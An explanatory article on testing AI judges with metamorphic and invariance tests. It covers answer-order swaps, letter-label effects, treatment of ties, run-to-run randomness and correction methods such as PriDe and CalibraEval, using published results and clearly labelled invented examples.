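# Invariance Tests for AI Judges: Do Verdicts Survive Changes That Preserve Meaning?

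## Testing a judge without knowing the right answers

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. Its evaluation is called a verdict. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, grade benchmark answers, filter training data and flag unsafe replies, mainly because a judge can evaluate many responses without human annotators. Often there is no list of correct verdicts, so developers cannot directly measure how good a judge is. Invariance tests offer indirect evidence. A tester changes the judge's input in a way that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of two answers, and counts how often the verdict changes.

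### Judge formats

AI judges commonly use one of three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) expresses this as a function from an instruction i and two responses (r_m, r_n) to a choice s, which is either m or n. In scoring, the judge reads one answer and returns a number. In labelling, it returns a category instead, such as safe or unsafe.

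The prompts behind these formats are short. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that lists four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and asks for a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The paper's comparison prompt allows A, B or a tie, with the tie reserved for indistinguishable responses. When a reference answer is available, some judges also get it for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

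The format limits what a test can detect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate 15,406 candidate training examples under five formats. A 0–100 scale had the resolution of only 7 to 12 equally used levels, and a yes/no verdict left the top score tied in 77–78% of prompts. Rates of changed verdicts are therefore not comparable across formats. A yes/no verdict can stay the same after a transformation that would have lowered the same answer's score by fifteen points, and a score that moves from 82 to 84 has technically changed, but few people care about a difference that small. Anyone who tests a scoring judge has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a change.

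### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced the problem of testing without known answers long before language models existed. They call any mechanism for determining whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. The oracle problem arises when none exists or using one is impractical. For an AI judge, the natural oracle is a set of gold labels, which are verdicts the tester accepts as correct, usually because they come from human annotators or an objective answer key.

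Gold labels are expensive, and they can also be hard to define. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that language models produce open-ended outputs, that one input can have several valid responses, and that human labellers may disagree about what a correct response looks like. Even when labels exist, they cover only some inputs. The usual practice is to check a judge against human raters on a small validation set. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a paper on stress-testing judges, treats the resulting agreement as weak assurance about how the judge will behave when formatting, phrasing or length varies.

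A way around this problem comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998). Chen, Cheung and Yiu objected that testers discarded every test case a program passed, and they proposed building new test cases from those instead. The resulting method, metamorphic testing, turned out not to need an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers.

The standard illustration is the sine function, here in the version that Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give. A program computes sin(12), with the angle in radians, and returns −0.5365. Is that right? Without a table or a second program that one trusts, there is no telling. But trigonometry guarantees that

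sin(π − x) = sin x

for every x. The tester therefore runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester has learned this without ever knowing the value of sin(12). The original input, 12, is the source input; π − 12 is the follow-up input. The rule that connects them is a metamorphic relation: a statement of how the outputs on an original input and on its transformed version must relate if the system is correct.

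An example from the 1998 report is closer to what happens with judges. The order in which linear equations are written does not affect their solution. Chen and colleagues took a program for solving such equations that had a small bug in the step that selects which equation to work with next. On one system of three equations, the program returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), but when the second and third equations are swapped, it reports that no solution exists. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not reveal the bug, because that answer is correct, but swapping the equations does.

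### Invariance and directional relations

Write J for the judge, x for everything the judge reads (its instructions, the question, the answer or answers), and T for a transformation, a defined change to x. An invariance relation requires the verdict to stay the same:

J(T(x)) = J(x)

For an order swap, let x be a question q with answers a and b, in that order, and let T(x) be q with b first and a second. A correct judge must choose the same answer both times, so if J returns "first" or "second", its output must change after the swap. A judge that returns "first" both times has chosen a and then b, so it fails the test.

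A directional relation requires the verdict to change in a stated direction. For example, if a tester inserts a false date into an accurate answer, a judge of factual accuracy should lower its score.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied both kinds of relation to language models with CheckList, a testing method and software tool, and credited metamorphic testing for the idea. One invariance test swapped place names for other place names in tweets sent to airlines, which should not change the sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these tests, where a failure meant that the prediction changed and the predicted probability moved by more than 0.1. A directional test added phrases such as "You are lame." to the end of tweets. This should not raise the sentiment score, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

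Another CheckList test is nearly the same as the order swap for judges. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. If one question duplicates another, the reverse is also true, so their order should not matter. Swapping the questions changed 4.4% of BERT's predictions and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. Both models scored above 91% accuracy on the standard dataset, better than humans by the benchmark's own measure, but that figure would not have revealed the fault.

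By 2026 researchers were applying the method to judges under its original name, metamorphic testing. One example is *SANE* (2026), whose full title is *Automated Scorer-Specific Metamorphic Testing for LLM Judges*.

All of this assumes that the transformation T should not change the verdict. A transformation is meaning-preserving if it changes nothing relevant to the criterion the judge applies, so the same edit can be meaning-preserving for one judge and not for another. For example, correcting the spelling in an answer should not affect a verdict on factual accuracy, but it may properly affect a verdict on writing quality.

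### What a pass is worth

A metamorphic relation is a property that every correct system must have. For example, every correct sine program satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, so a program that violates this relation is faulty. A program that satisfies it can still be faulty, such as one that returns 0 for every input.

A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 passes every invariance test, and one that always picks the longer answer passes every test that swaps the order of the answers. Directional relations catch some of these judges, since the judge that always returns 7 fails any test in which the score has to fall. It still passes weaker tests in which the score must not rise, such as CheckList's sentiment tests. When the commercial sentiment services all correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair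 enough to fail such simple tests.

For conventional software, a pass seems to be fairly informative. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first twenty years, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) report an experiment on six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. They also warn that even a complete set of relations might not be equivalent to an oracle.

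Language models look worse, and the best evidence is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). They searched 1,024 papers, kept 44 that stated usable relations (none older than 2018), and extracted 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, extracting relations between entities, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. All three models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

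Because the datasets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could look behind the passes:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The right-hand column shows that the relations flagged only 10 of the roughly 37 wrong answers in every 100 tests. The other 27 passed. Some of those are artefacts, because several answers can be right in relation extraction while the dataset accepts only one. But the pattern also holds in natural language inference, where the model chooses from just three labels. There, 23% of tests passed on a wrong answer and 6% failed on one. This is probably because a model that misreads a sentence tends to misread its paraphrase in the same way, and the test can't distinguish two matching wrong answers from two matching right ones. Settling what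 this implies for the accuracy of judges requires human labels.

In the 11% of tests in the lower left corner, the method found problems that an ordinary check against the label would have missed, because the original answer was correct. The error was probably in the answer to the transformed input, but a violation shows only that something went wrong in the pair, not which verdict was faulty.

### Two false alarms

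A violation shows a fault only if the same input always gives the same output and the transformation does exactly what it is meant to do. Both conditions are easily met when testing a sine program. But AI judges regularly give different verdicts on the same input, and transformations of natural language regularly don't do exactly what they are meant to.

A judge's verdict can change through randomness alone. Suppose a judge repeatedly receives the same pair of answers and picks one of them 80% of the time. Any two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A tester who swaps the order of such pairs and finds that the verdict changes in 32% of them has therefore learned nothing about the effect of order. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls random sampling) to zero reduces the problem but does not always remove it, because, as Cho and colleagues note, some models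 still choose at random between equally likely continuations. Testers can account for this by measuring repeat agreement, the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict on identical input, and using it as a baseline. By Chen and colleagues' definition in the 2018 review, plain repetition is not a metamorphic relation, because a relation has to involve different inputs.

Cho and colleagues ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the original run, 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems generous, since the other 38% failed in no more than half of the runs. They also repeated only the failures, so it is unclear how many of the passing tests would have failed if rerun.

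The other false alarm arises when the transformation changes the meaning. For example, one relation that Cho and colleagues tested is that a misspelling should not alter the answer to a question. In "What is the capital of Chile?", their software changed "capital" to "apitpul", and a different answer to that question can't fairly be blamed on the model. In subtler cases, whether a change preserves meaning depends on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" leaves a question about buildings intact, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score.

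To find out how common such cases are, three of the researchers read a sample of violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another; Terragni, a co-author, later repeated the 937 along with the 62%. The researchers drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, so that a few failure-prone relations would not dominate the sample. The 62% is therefore an average over relations, some far more reliable than others, and not an estimate of the share of real faults among all recorded violations.

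Bad transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Many of the rest came from comparing free text, as when the software treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. Judges mostly avoid this problem because their verdicts come from a short fixed list. The same is true of answers in natural language inference, where the hand-checkers found no comparison errors.

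Repeating the run deals with randomness, but it does not help when a transformation has changed the meaning, and it can make matters worse. Among the violations that the researchers had read, those caused by a bad transformation failed in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real faults. When the question has changed, a different answer is appropriate, and the model will give one again on the next run. A tester who keeps only the violations that recur every time will therefore discard a larger share of the real faults than of the bad transformations, and somebody still has to read the transformed text.

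## Swapping the order of the two answers

An order swap largely avoids the problem of transformations that change meaning. It leaves the wording of both answers intact, so nobody has to check whether a rewrite kept the meaning. The test requires one extra call per pair, and researchers have run it on AI judges since at least 2023.

### The MT-Bench test

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, for comparing chatbots. They argued that a strong model such as GPT-4 could judge the answers in place of human raters. One of their concerns was position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

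To measure it, they needed pairs with no obvious winner. They sent the first turn of every question to GPT-3.5 twice, at a temperature of 0.7, which produced two similar answers from the same model. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
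| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of all 80 pairs, so GPT-4 gave the same result on 52 pairs and favoured the first answer on 24. Part of what looked like a preference for a place was a preference for a name. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of its remaining changes favoured the second answer. GPT-4 hardly moved. (Letters and names are a separate cause, and a plain order swap cannot isolate them.)

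These figures come from a test that Zheng and colleagues describe as hard, because even humans sometimes cannot tell the answers apart. The researchers found less position bias in some other settings, so the figures are not general error rates. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The researchers did not adopt the longer prompt, which cost four times as much, and they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

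They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. Any other result was a tie. They also considered putting the answers in random order and calling the judge once. Over many pairs, this stops position bias from helping one chatbot more than another, but any single verdict may still be due to the order of the answers.

### Computing swap consistency

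Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and may declare a tie. Call the two answers a and b, and translate every verdict from positions back into answers, so that choosing the second answer when b comes first counts as choosing a. Here are some invented results:

| | b first: chose a | b first: tie | b first: chose b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first: chose a | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| a first: tie | 3 | 8 | 4 |
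| a first: chose b | 3 | 2 | 22 |

Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Those pairs lie on the diagonal, so swap consistency is (40 + 8 + 22) / 100 = 70%.

On the other 30 pairs, the judge favoured one position. It chose whichever answer came first on 12 of them and whichever came second on 3. On the remaining 15, it chose an answer in one order and declared a tie in the other. Ten of those choices went to the first answer (6 + 4) and five to the second (3 + 2). The first-position share is the share of changed verdicts that favour the first answer, which is (12 + 10) / 30 = 73% in this example. For GPT-4 in the MT-Bench test, it was 30 / 35, or 86%.

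When this judge compares two chatbots, the order of the answers has a large effect on the margin. If a's answer always comes first, a beats b by 58 to 27. If b's answer always comes first, a wins by only 46 to 38. Under the MT-Bench rule, a wins by 40 to 22, with 38 ties.

The 70% depends on a decision about ties. A tester might say that moving from a choice to a tie is only half a change of mind and count nothing but full reversals. Another might drop every pair with a tie in it, and a third might forbid ties altogether. The last option needs an assumption about what the judge would do instead, and the table tries two:

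| Treatment of ties | Swap consistency | First-position share |
|---|---|---|
| A tie must stay a tie | 70 / 100 = 70% | 22 / 30 = 73% |
| Only full reversals count as changes | 85 / 100 = 85% | 12 / 15 = 80% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 62 / 77 = 81% | 12 / 15 = 80% |
| No ties; the judge tosses a coin instead | 73.5 / 100 = 73.5% | 19 / 26.5 = 72% |
| No ties; the judge picks the first answer instead | 67 / 100 = 67% | 30 / 33 = 91% |

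The same judge can score anywhere from 67% to 85% with the same judgments of the same pairs. If ties are allowed and must stay ties after the swap, a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 100%.

When judges use a graded scale, a swap test must also specify whether the strength of their preference has to match. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 language models judge one another's advice on personal conflicts. Each judge compared a response with one from a fixed reference model, in both orders, and gave one of four ratings: A much better, A better, B better or B much better. Ties were not allowed. Zhao and colleagues count a pair of ratings as consistent if both favour the same answer, even if the strength differs, so "A much better" followed by "B better" after the swap passes. Of the 16 possible combinations, 8 pass. If the strength also had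 to match, only 4 would pass, and each judge's score would fall or stay the same.

On this measure the judges averaged 49.2%, from 23.5% for Qwen1.5-32B to 74.6% for Claude 3 Opus. Tossing a coin would give 50%. That comparison is more useful than it looks. Suppose a judge must choose, ignores the order, and picks a with probability p each time. Its two verdicts match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

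which is never below one half. A forced-choice judge that scores well under 50% over many pairs must therefore be responding to the order, however random it is. Eight of the 20 judges fell below that line. Qwen1.5-32B favoured the same position both times in about three quarters of its comparisons. This argument fails once ties are allowed, because three possible verdicts leave more room for two random ones to differ.

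### Separating order from randomness

Above 50%, chance alone could explain the changed verdicts, so the tester needs repeat agreement as a baseline, measured in each order.

Suppose a judge sees one pair ten times in each order. It picks a in nine of the ten runs when a comes first, and in six of the ten when b comes first. Treat those as probabilities, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. One run from each order will then disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. But two runs in the same order also disagree, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 when a is first and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 when b is first, or 0.33 on average. The excess flip rate, which is the rate of changed verdicts under the swap minus the rate under plain repetition, is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. For a judge that picks one of two answers, with independent runs, the algebra always reduces to

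excess flip rate = (p − q)².

So most of the 42% was randomness. Squaring also makes a moderate order effect look small. The order moved this judge's preference by 30 percentage points, but the excess is only 9 points.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied how much verdicts vary between runs, which earlier work had mostly not done. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) documented position bias and proposed judging both orders to reduce it, but according to Yagubyan, it tested each condition only once. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict for their task.

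Yagubyan takes this to mean that roughly one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. That estimate is too low, because either run can depart from the majority. The task-by-task results for GPT-4o-mini imply that two randomly chosen runs would disagree at least 18% of the time. Disagreement varied widely across tasks, with more than 20% of runs in the minority on eight tasks and all 50 runs agreeing on several others. At temperature 0, with ten runs per task, the average share of runs in the minority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

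The experiment is a flawed baseline for swap tests, though, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, and some of the variation may be an order effect. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's runs on one task still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small computational differences on the provider's servers, but a deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would also produce an even split if the order kept changing.

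The paper's figure for position bias is doubtful for a related reason. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%), but the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. The second meaning fits the data better. On some tasks all 50 verdicts were the same, and a judge that chose the same position through 50 shuffles would have to be ignoring the answers. If "A" does mean GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 72% may reflect a preference for answers from the judge's own model, which Yagubyan lists as a possible confound.

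### Rates measured in 2026

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger swap test. Each pair has two versions of a chatbot's response, with an advertisement for the same product in different places. Eight judges answered six questions about each of 1,548 pairs, such as which version reads more naturally and which advertisement is easier to notice. They answered once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label. Under the strict rule, which requires a tie to stay a tie, the mean swap error (100% minus swap consistency) over the eight judges was 31.4%.

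| Judge | Swap error, all six questions | Chose the first version overall (labelled / unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 24.4% | 47% / 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49% / 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.1% | 47% / 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.9% | 37% / 35% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 31.0% | 42% / 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36.7% | 39% / 39% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 36.7% | 54% / 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 36% / 37% |

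The last column covers only the question of overall preference and leaves out ties. In the 2023 MT-Bench test, all three judges favoured the first answer under the default prompt. In this table, only Llama-4-Maverick does, and most of the others favour the second. GPT-5.4 favours neither position by much, yet nearly a quarter of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. A judge can split its verdicts evenly between positions and still be unstable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so an unknown part of every figure in the middle column comes from random variation between runs.

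The rates also depend heavily on the question. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its verdicts on overall preference and 52% on which advertisement it would be more likely to click. Language models don't shop, which may explain why the answers to the second question are close to arbitrary.

Ties matter here too, because the prompt told the judges to declare a tie whenever they were unsure. On whether the unlabelled advertisement leaves the rest of the response useful, Gemini-3.1-Pro had an error of only 12%, but it declared a tie on 91% of those pairs in the original order. At least nine in ten of its consistent verdicts must therefore have been ties both times. On overall preference, where it declared a tie on only 2% of the unlabelled pairs, its error was 33%. But frequent ties don't guarantee a low error. Llama-4-Maverick declared ties on 79% of the pairs for the same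 usefulness question and still changed 32% of its verdicts.

Smaller models can do far worse. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries in both orders, at temperature 0. The judges had to reply with only the letter A, B, or C (for a tie).

| Judge | Changed verdicts out of 1,000 | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
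|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The other changes are apparently pairs on which the judge declared a tie in one order only. All three judges favoured the second summary, but how strongly depends on the denominator. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second summary in both orders on 7% of all pairs, 48% of the changed verdicts, and 64% of the 106 pairs on which it chose the same position in both orders. For Claude-Haiku-4.5 the figures are 79%, 87% and 99.9%. Quoting only the last percentage would make DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bias look serious, though it affected few verdicts. Claude-Haiku-4.5's result is bad on any denominator, but the second summary was always labelled B, so the cause may be the letter rather than the position.

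Zhang and colleagues treat position bias as a systematic distortion and not as noise, citing among others *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study devoted to the subject. Their model of it is simple. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer a over answer b, and β the pull of the first position. The log-odds of choosing a over b are then

2(θ + β) when a comes first, and 2(θ − β) when b comes first.

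Swapping the answers leaves θ unchanged and reverses the sign of β. Adding the two log-odds and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the swapped log-odds from the original and dividing by four gives β. If a is only ever shown first, a judge that favors a can't be distinguished from one that favors the first position.

The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where a negative number means a bias towards the second position. The three models would choose the second summary about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively, when both summaries were equally good and the model didn't declare a tie.

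In this model, swap consistency depends on the pairs as well as the judge. Swapping the answers changes the more likely choice only when β is larger in magnitude than θ. The same judge will therefore look consistent on lopsided pairs and inconsistent on close ones, so it is risky to compare consistency rates from different datasets. One weakness is that the model gives each judge a single β. In LLMAdBench, GPT-5.4 had no overall lean toward either position but changed many verdicts, which would require either a lot of randomness or a position bias that varies from pair to pair.

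### Human annotators

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared how swapping the answers affects human annotators and GPT-4-32K, as part of an evaluation of 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages. The researchers repeated 10% of their pairs, just under 2,000, with the answers in the opposite order. Three annotators judged each pair, with the majority deciding, and GPT-4-32K judged the same pairs alone. Both could declare a tie. On average, the annotators and GPT-4-32K each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. Watts and colleagues conclude that neither has much position bias, and they note that this contradicts Wang and colleagues.

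The gap between this result and the 65% for GPT-4 in MT-Bench is probably largely due to how the studies paired answers. Zheng and colleagues deliberately compared two answers from the same model. Watts and colleagues compared every chatbot with every other, so they often paired a strong model with one that could barely write the language.

The comparison also favors the humans, because a majority vote of three is more consistent than one person's verdict. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 85% of the time, two individual verdicts will agree about 75% of the time, but two majority verdicts will agree about 89% of the time. GPT-4-32K matched the panel without majority voting, so it may have been more consistent than a typical annotator on these pairs. It also declared fewer ties than the annotators. When both answers contained made-up claims, it picked a winner in 87%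 of cases, compared with 53% for the humans.

LLMAdBench provides a weaker comparison with humans. Its annotators chose the version on the left in about 51% of their non-tied judgments, which is closer to even than most of the AI judges were. This rules out a general preference for one side, but it doesn't show how often an individual annotator would have changed a verdict after a swap.

### When the order should matter

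Swapping the order of the answers is the least disputed of the relations that testers use on judges. Ai and colleagues call the swap semantics-preserving, and it is hard to see how anyone could object when the two answers are self-contained, because which one is better can't depend on which one the judge read first. People show order effects too, but nobody defends them as good judgment. Other relations are easier to dispute, since a paraphrase may be clumsier than the original and a longer answer may really be more helpful.

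Swapping the two answers changes the prompt's meaning when something in it depends on their order. Suppose a developer asks a model to revise an answer and the revision begins "I have corrected the date in the version above". If the revision comes first, "the version above" refers to nothing, and a judge of clarity may fairly mark the revision down. The tester has to remove such sentences or leave the pair out of the test.

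Instructions can also give the positions different roles. A prompt might describe the first answer as the current system's and tell the judge to prefer the second only if it is clearly better. Swapping the answers then changes which one must be clearly better to win, so the judge is right to change its verdict on a close pair. To keep the test valid, the tester must move the description along with the answer. In conversations with several turns, the tester must likewise move all of each assistant's turns together.

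The verdict format creates another exception. If the two answers are identical, swapping them doesn't change the prompt, so a deterministic judge that has to pick a winner will pick the same position twice and fail the test. Very similar answers come close to this situation, which is a good reason to allow ties even though they complicate the arithmetic. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested could declare a tie, and they always did so when the two answers were identical.

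## Changing the letters that name the options

An ordinary swap moves the answers but not the letters, so an answer that goes from second place to first also goes from B to A. A judge that chooses the second answer in both orders may favour either the last answer or the letter B. The bias that Zhang and colleagues estimate from swapped pairs combines the two in a single number. Changing the letters may help if the judge favours B, but it won't if the judge favours the last answer.

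### Crossing two orders with two letter assignments

To separate the two causes, a tester shows each pair in both orders and assigns the letters both ways within each order. That takes four prompts instead of two. In two of them, the judge reads the answer labeled B before the answer labeled A.

Suppose a judge must choose between answers a and b, and a tester runs each prompt many times. These invented figures are the share of runs in which the judge chose a:

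| | a has the letter A | a has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| a comes first | 80% | 50% |
| a comes second | 70% | 40% |

Answer a wins 65% of the time on average when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, a position effect of 10 points. It wins 75% of the time on average when labeled A and 45% when labeled B, a letter effect of 30 points. The ordinary swap compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it shows a difference of 40 points, the sum of the two effects. A tester who ran only this swap would probably call the whole difference position bias.

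The effects can also cancel. If being listed first raises an answer's win rate by 10 points and the letter A lowers it by 10, answer a might win 60% of the time in both prompts of an ordinary swap, and the judge would look unbiased. With the backward-lettered prompts, a would win 70% of the time when listed first and 50% when listed second.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up, and the four prompts allow one check. The two diagonals should have the same sum, as they do here (80 + 40 = 50 + 70). But the sums could still match if a list starting with B confuses the judge and changes the size of the letter or position effect. With 100 runs per prompt, each effect has a standard error of about 5 points, so the position effect in this example would be barely distinguishable from chance.

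### Evidence from multiple-choice exams

Much of the early evidence comes from exam questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; not the MT-Bench team) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad set of four-option questions, moving every correct answer to A raised llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

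To find the cause, they shuffled the letters, so that B could name an option anywhere in the list. In another experiment they removed the letters and had the model select an option by its text. They measured bias through recall, the share of questions with a given correct letter that the model gets right. A model with no preference has similar recall for every letter, so the standard deviation across letters is close to zero. GPT-3.5 had these results on MMLU:

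| Names of the options | Standard deviation of recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| A/B/C/D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters broke the link between letter and position but hardly reduced the bias, while removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models mainly favour particular letters, and that position bias is less regular and depends on the model and task.

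The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers removed the letters for the open models, they also switched from measuring the probability of a letter to measuring the probability of an option's whole text. This change in method may account for part of the drop in bias. Some models, including llama-30B and falcon-40B, remained clearly biased without letters. In two Llama 2 models, the bias rose slightly on two of the benchmarks, which may mean that the effects of letter and position had been cancelling each other out.

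*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling and found that its effect varied too much between models to settle whether letters or places matter more. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the models still favoured some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. *Option Symbol Matters*, by Yang, Jian and Li, found that the choice of symbols by itself could change accuracy by about 10%. There is probably no general answer, so a tester has to measure the effects of both letters and places for the judge in question.

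### Estimating a prior over letters

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which needs no gold labels. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a product:

prior preference for the letter × belief in the answer that has the letter

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A names answer a, and 0.60 when A names answer b. PriDe takes the geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities, which is √(0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.69 for A and √(0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.28 for B. Each answer has had each letter once, so the answers' content affects both figures equally and cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior and rescaling gives answer a a 62% chance in either order.

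PriDe saves calls by estimating the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and reusing the average. It divides that average out of the judge's probabilities on the remaining questions, which then need only one call each. If the judge gives A a probability of 65% on a new pair, the correction lowers it to 43%, and the verdict changes to B.

PriDe moves the options but leaves the letters in place, so its prior combines the effects of letter and position, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. This is harmless if the aim is only to remove the combined effect. A more serious limit is that a single prior can correct only a bias that is about the same on every question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested corrections of this kind on 41 versions of open-weight models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The corrections evened out how often the models chose each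 letter, but almost as many answers as before changed when the options were reordered. If the bias had been the same on every question, dividing it out should have prevented most of those changes.

A common measure of bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, would hide this failure. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option appears equally often in every place, this measure equals the share of questions whose answer changes multiplied by how unevenly those answers fall on the letters. Suppose two models answer two-option questions. One changes its answer on 40% of questions and chooses A on 60% of those, so it scores 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. The other changes its answer on only 8% but always chooses A there, so it scores 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04. The scores match, though the first model changes its answer on five times as many questions.

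### Correcting judges with CalibraEval

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to judges that compare two answers. It sets out the four arrangements of the crossed design and uses three of them to fit a function, g, that turns the judge's raw probability for a letter into a corrected one. In the invented example above, the judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.80 when it names answer a in first place, 0.70 when it names a in second place, and 0.60 when it names b in first place. The corrected values for 0.80 and 0.70 should be equal, because A names the same answer in both cases. The corrected values for 0.80 and 0.60 should add up to 1, because A names a different answer in each case. Mapping 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.6, and 0.60 to 0.4, satisfies both conditions. Mapping everything to 0.5 also satisfies them but would be useless, so the fit includes an extra term to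 discourage it.

Li and colleagues also require that g never decreases. With two answers, g can therefore only move the cutoff, so that the judge picks A above a raw probability of, say, 0.65 instead of 0.5. PriDe also moves the cutoff, setting it equal to its prior for A, which is 0.71 in the example. Neither method can correct a judge whose bias toward a letter varies from pair to pair.

CalibraEval's gains were modest. Li and colleagues measured consistency across the arrangements with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Averaged over three datasets, CalibraEval raised GPT-3.5 from 40.7 to 45.8, compared with 44.0 for PriDe, and raised GPT-4o only from 78.1 to 78.5. The researchers fitted g on the same pairs they used to measure consistency, which favours the method, although they report that a tenth of the data was enough for most of the improvement. Instructing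 the judges to ignore position and letters lowered the average kappa for five of the six models.

They also fitted g with only the position condition or only the letter condition. Each helped, and they concluded that both biases matter. But as their equations are written, the letter condition puts b first, labeled A, and then a, labeled B. This is the ordinary swap, which changes letter and position together, so the comparison can't isolate the letter's effect.

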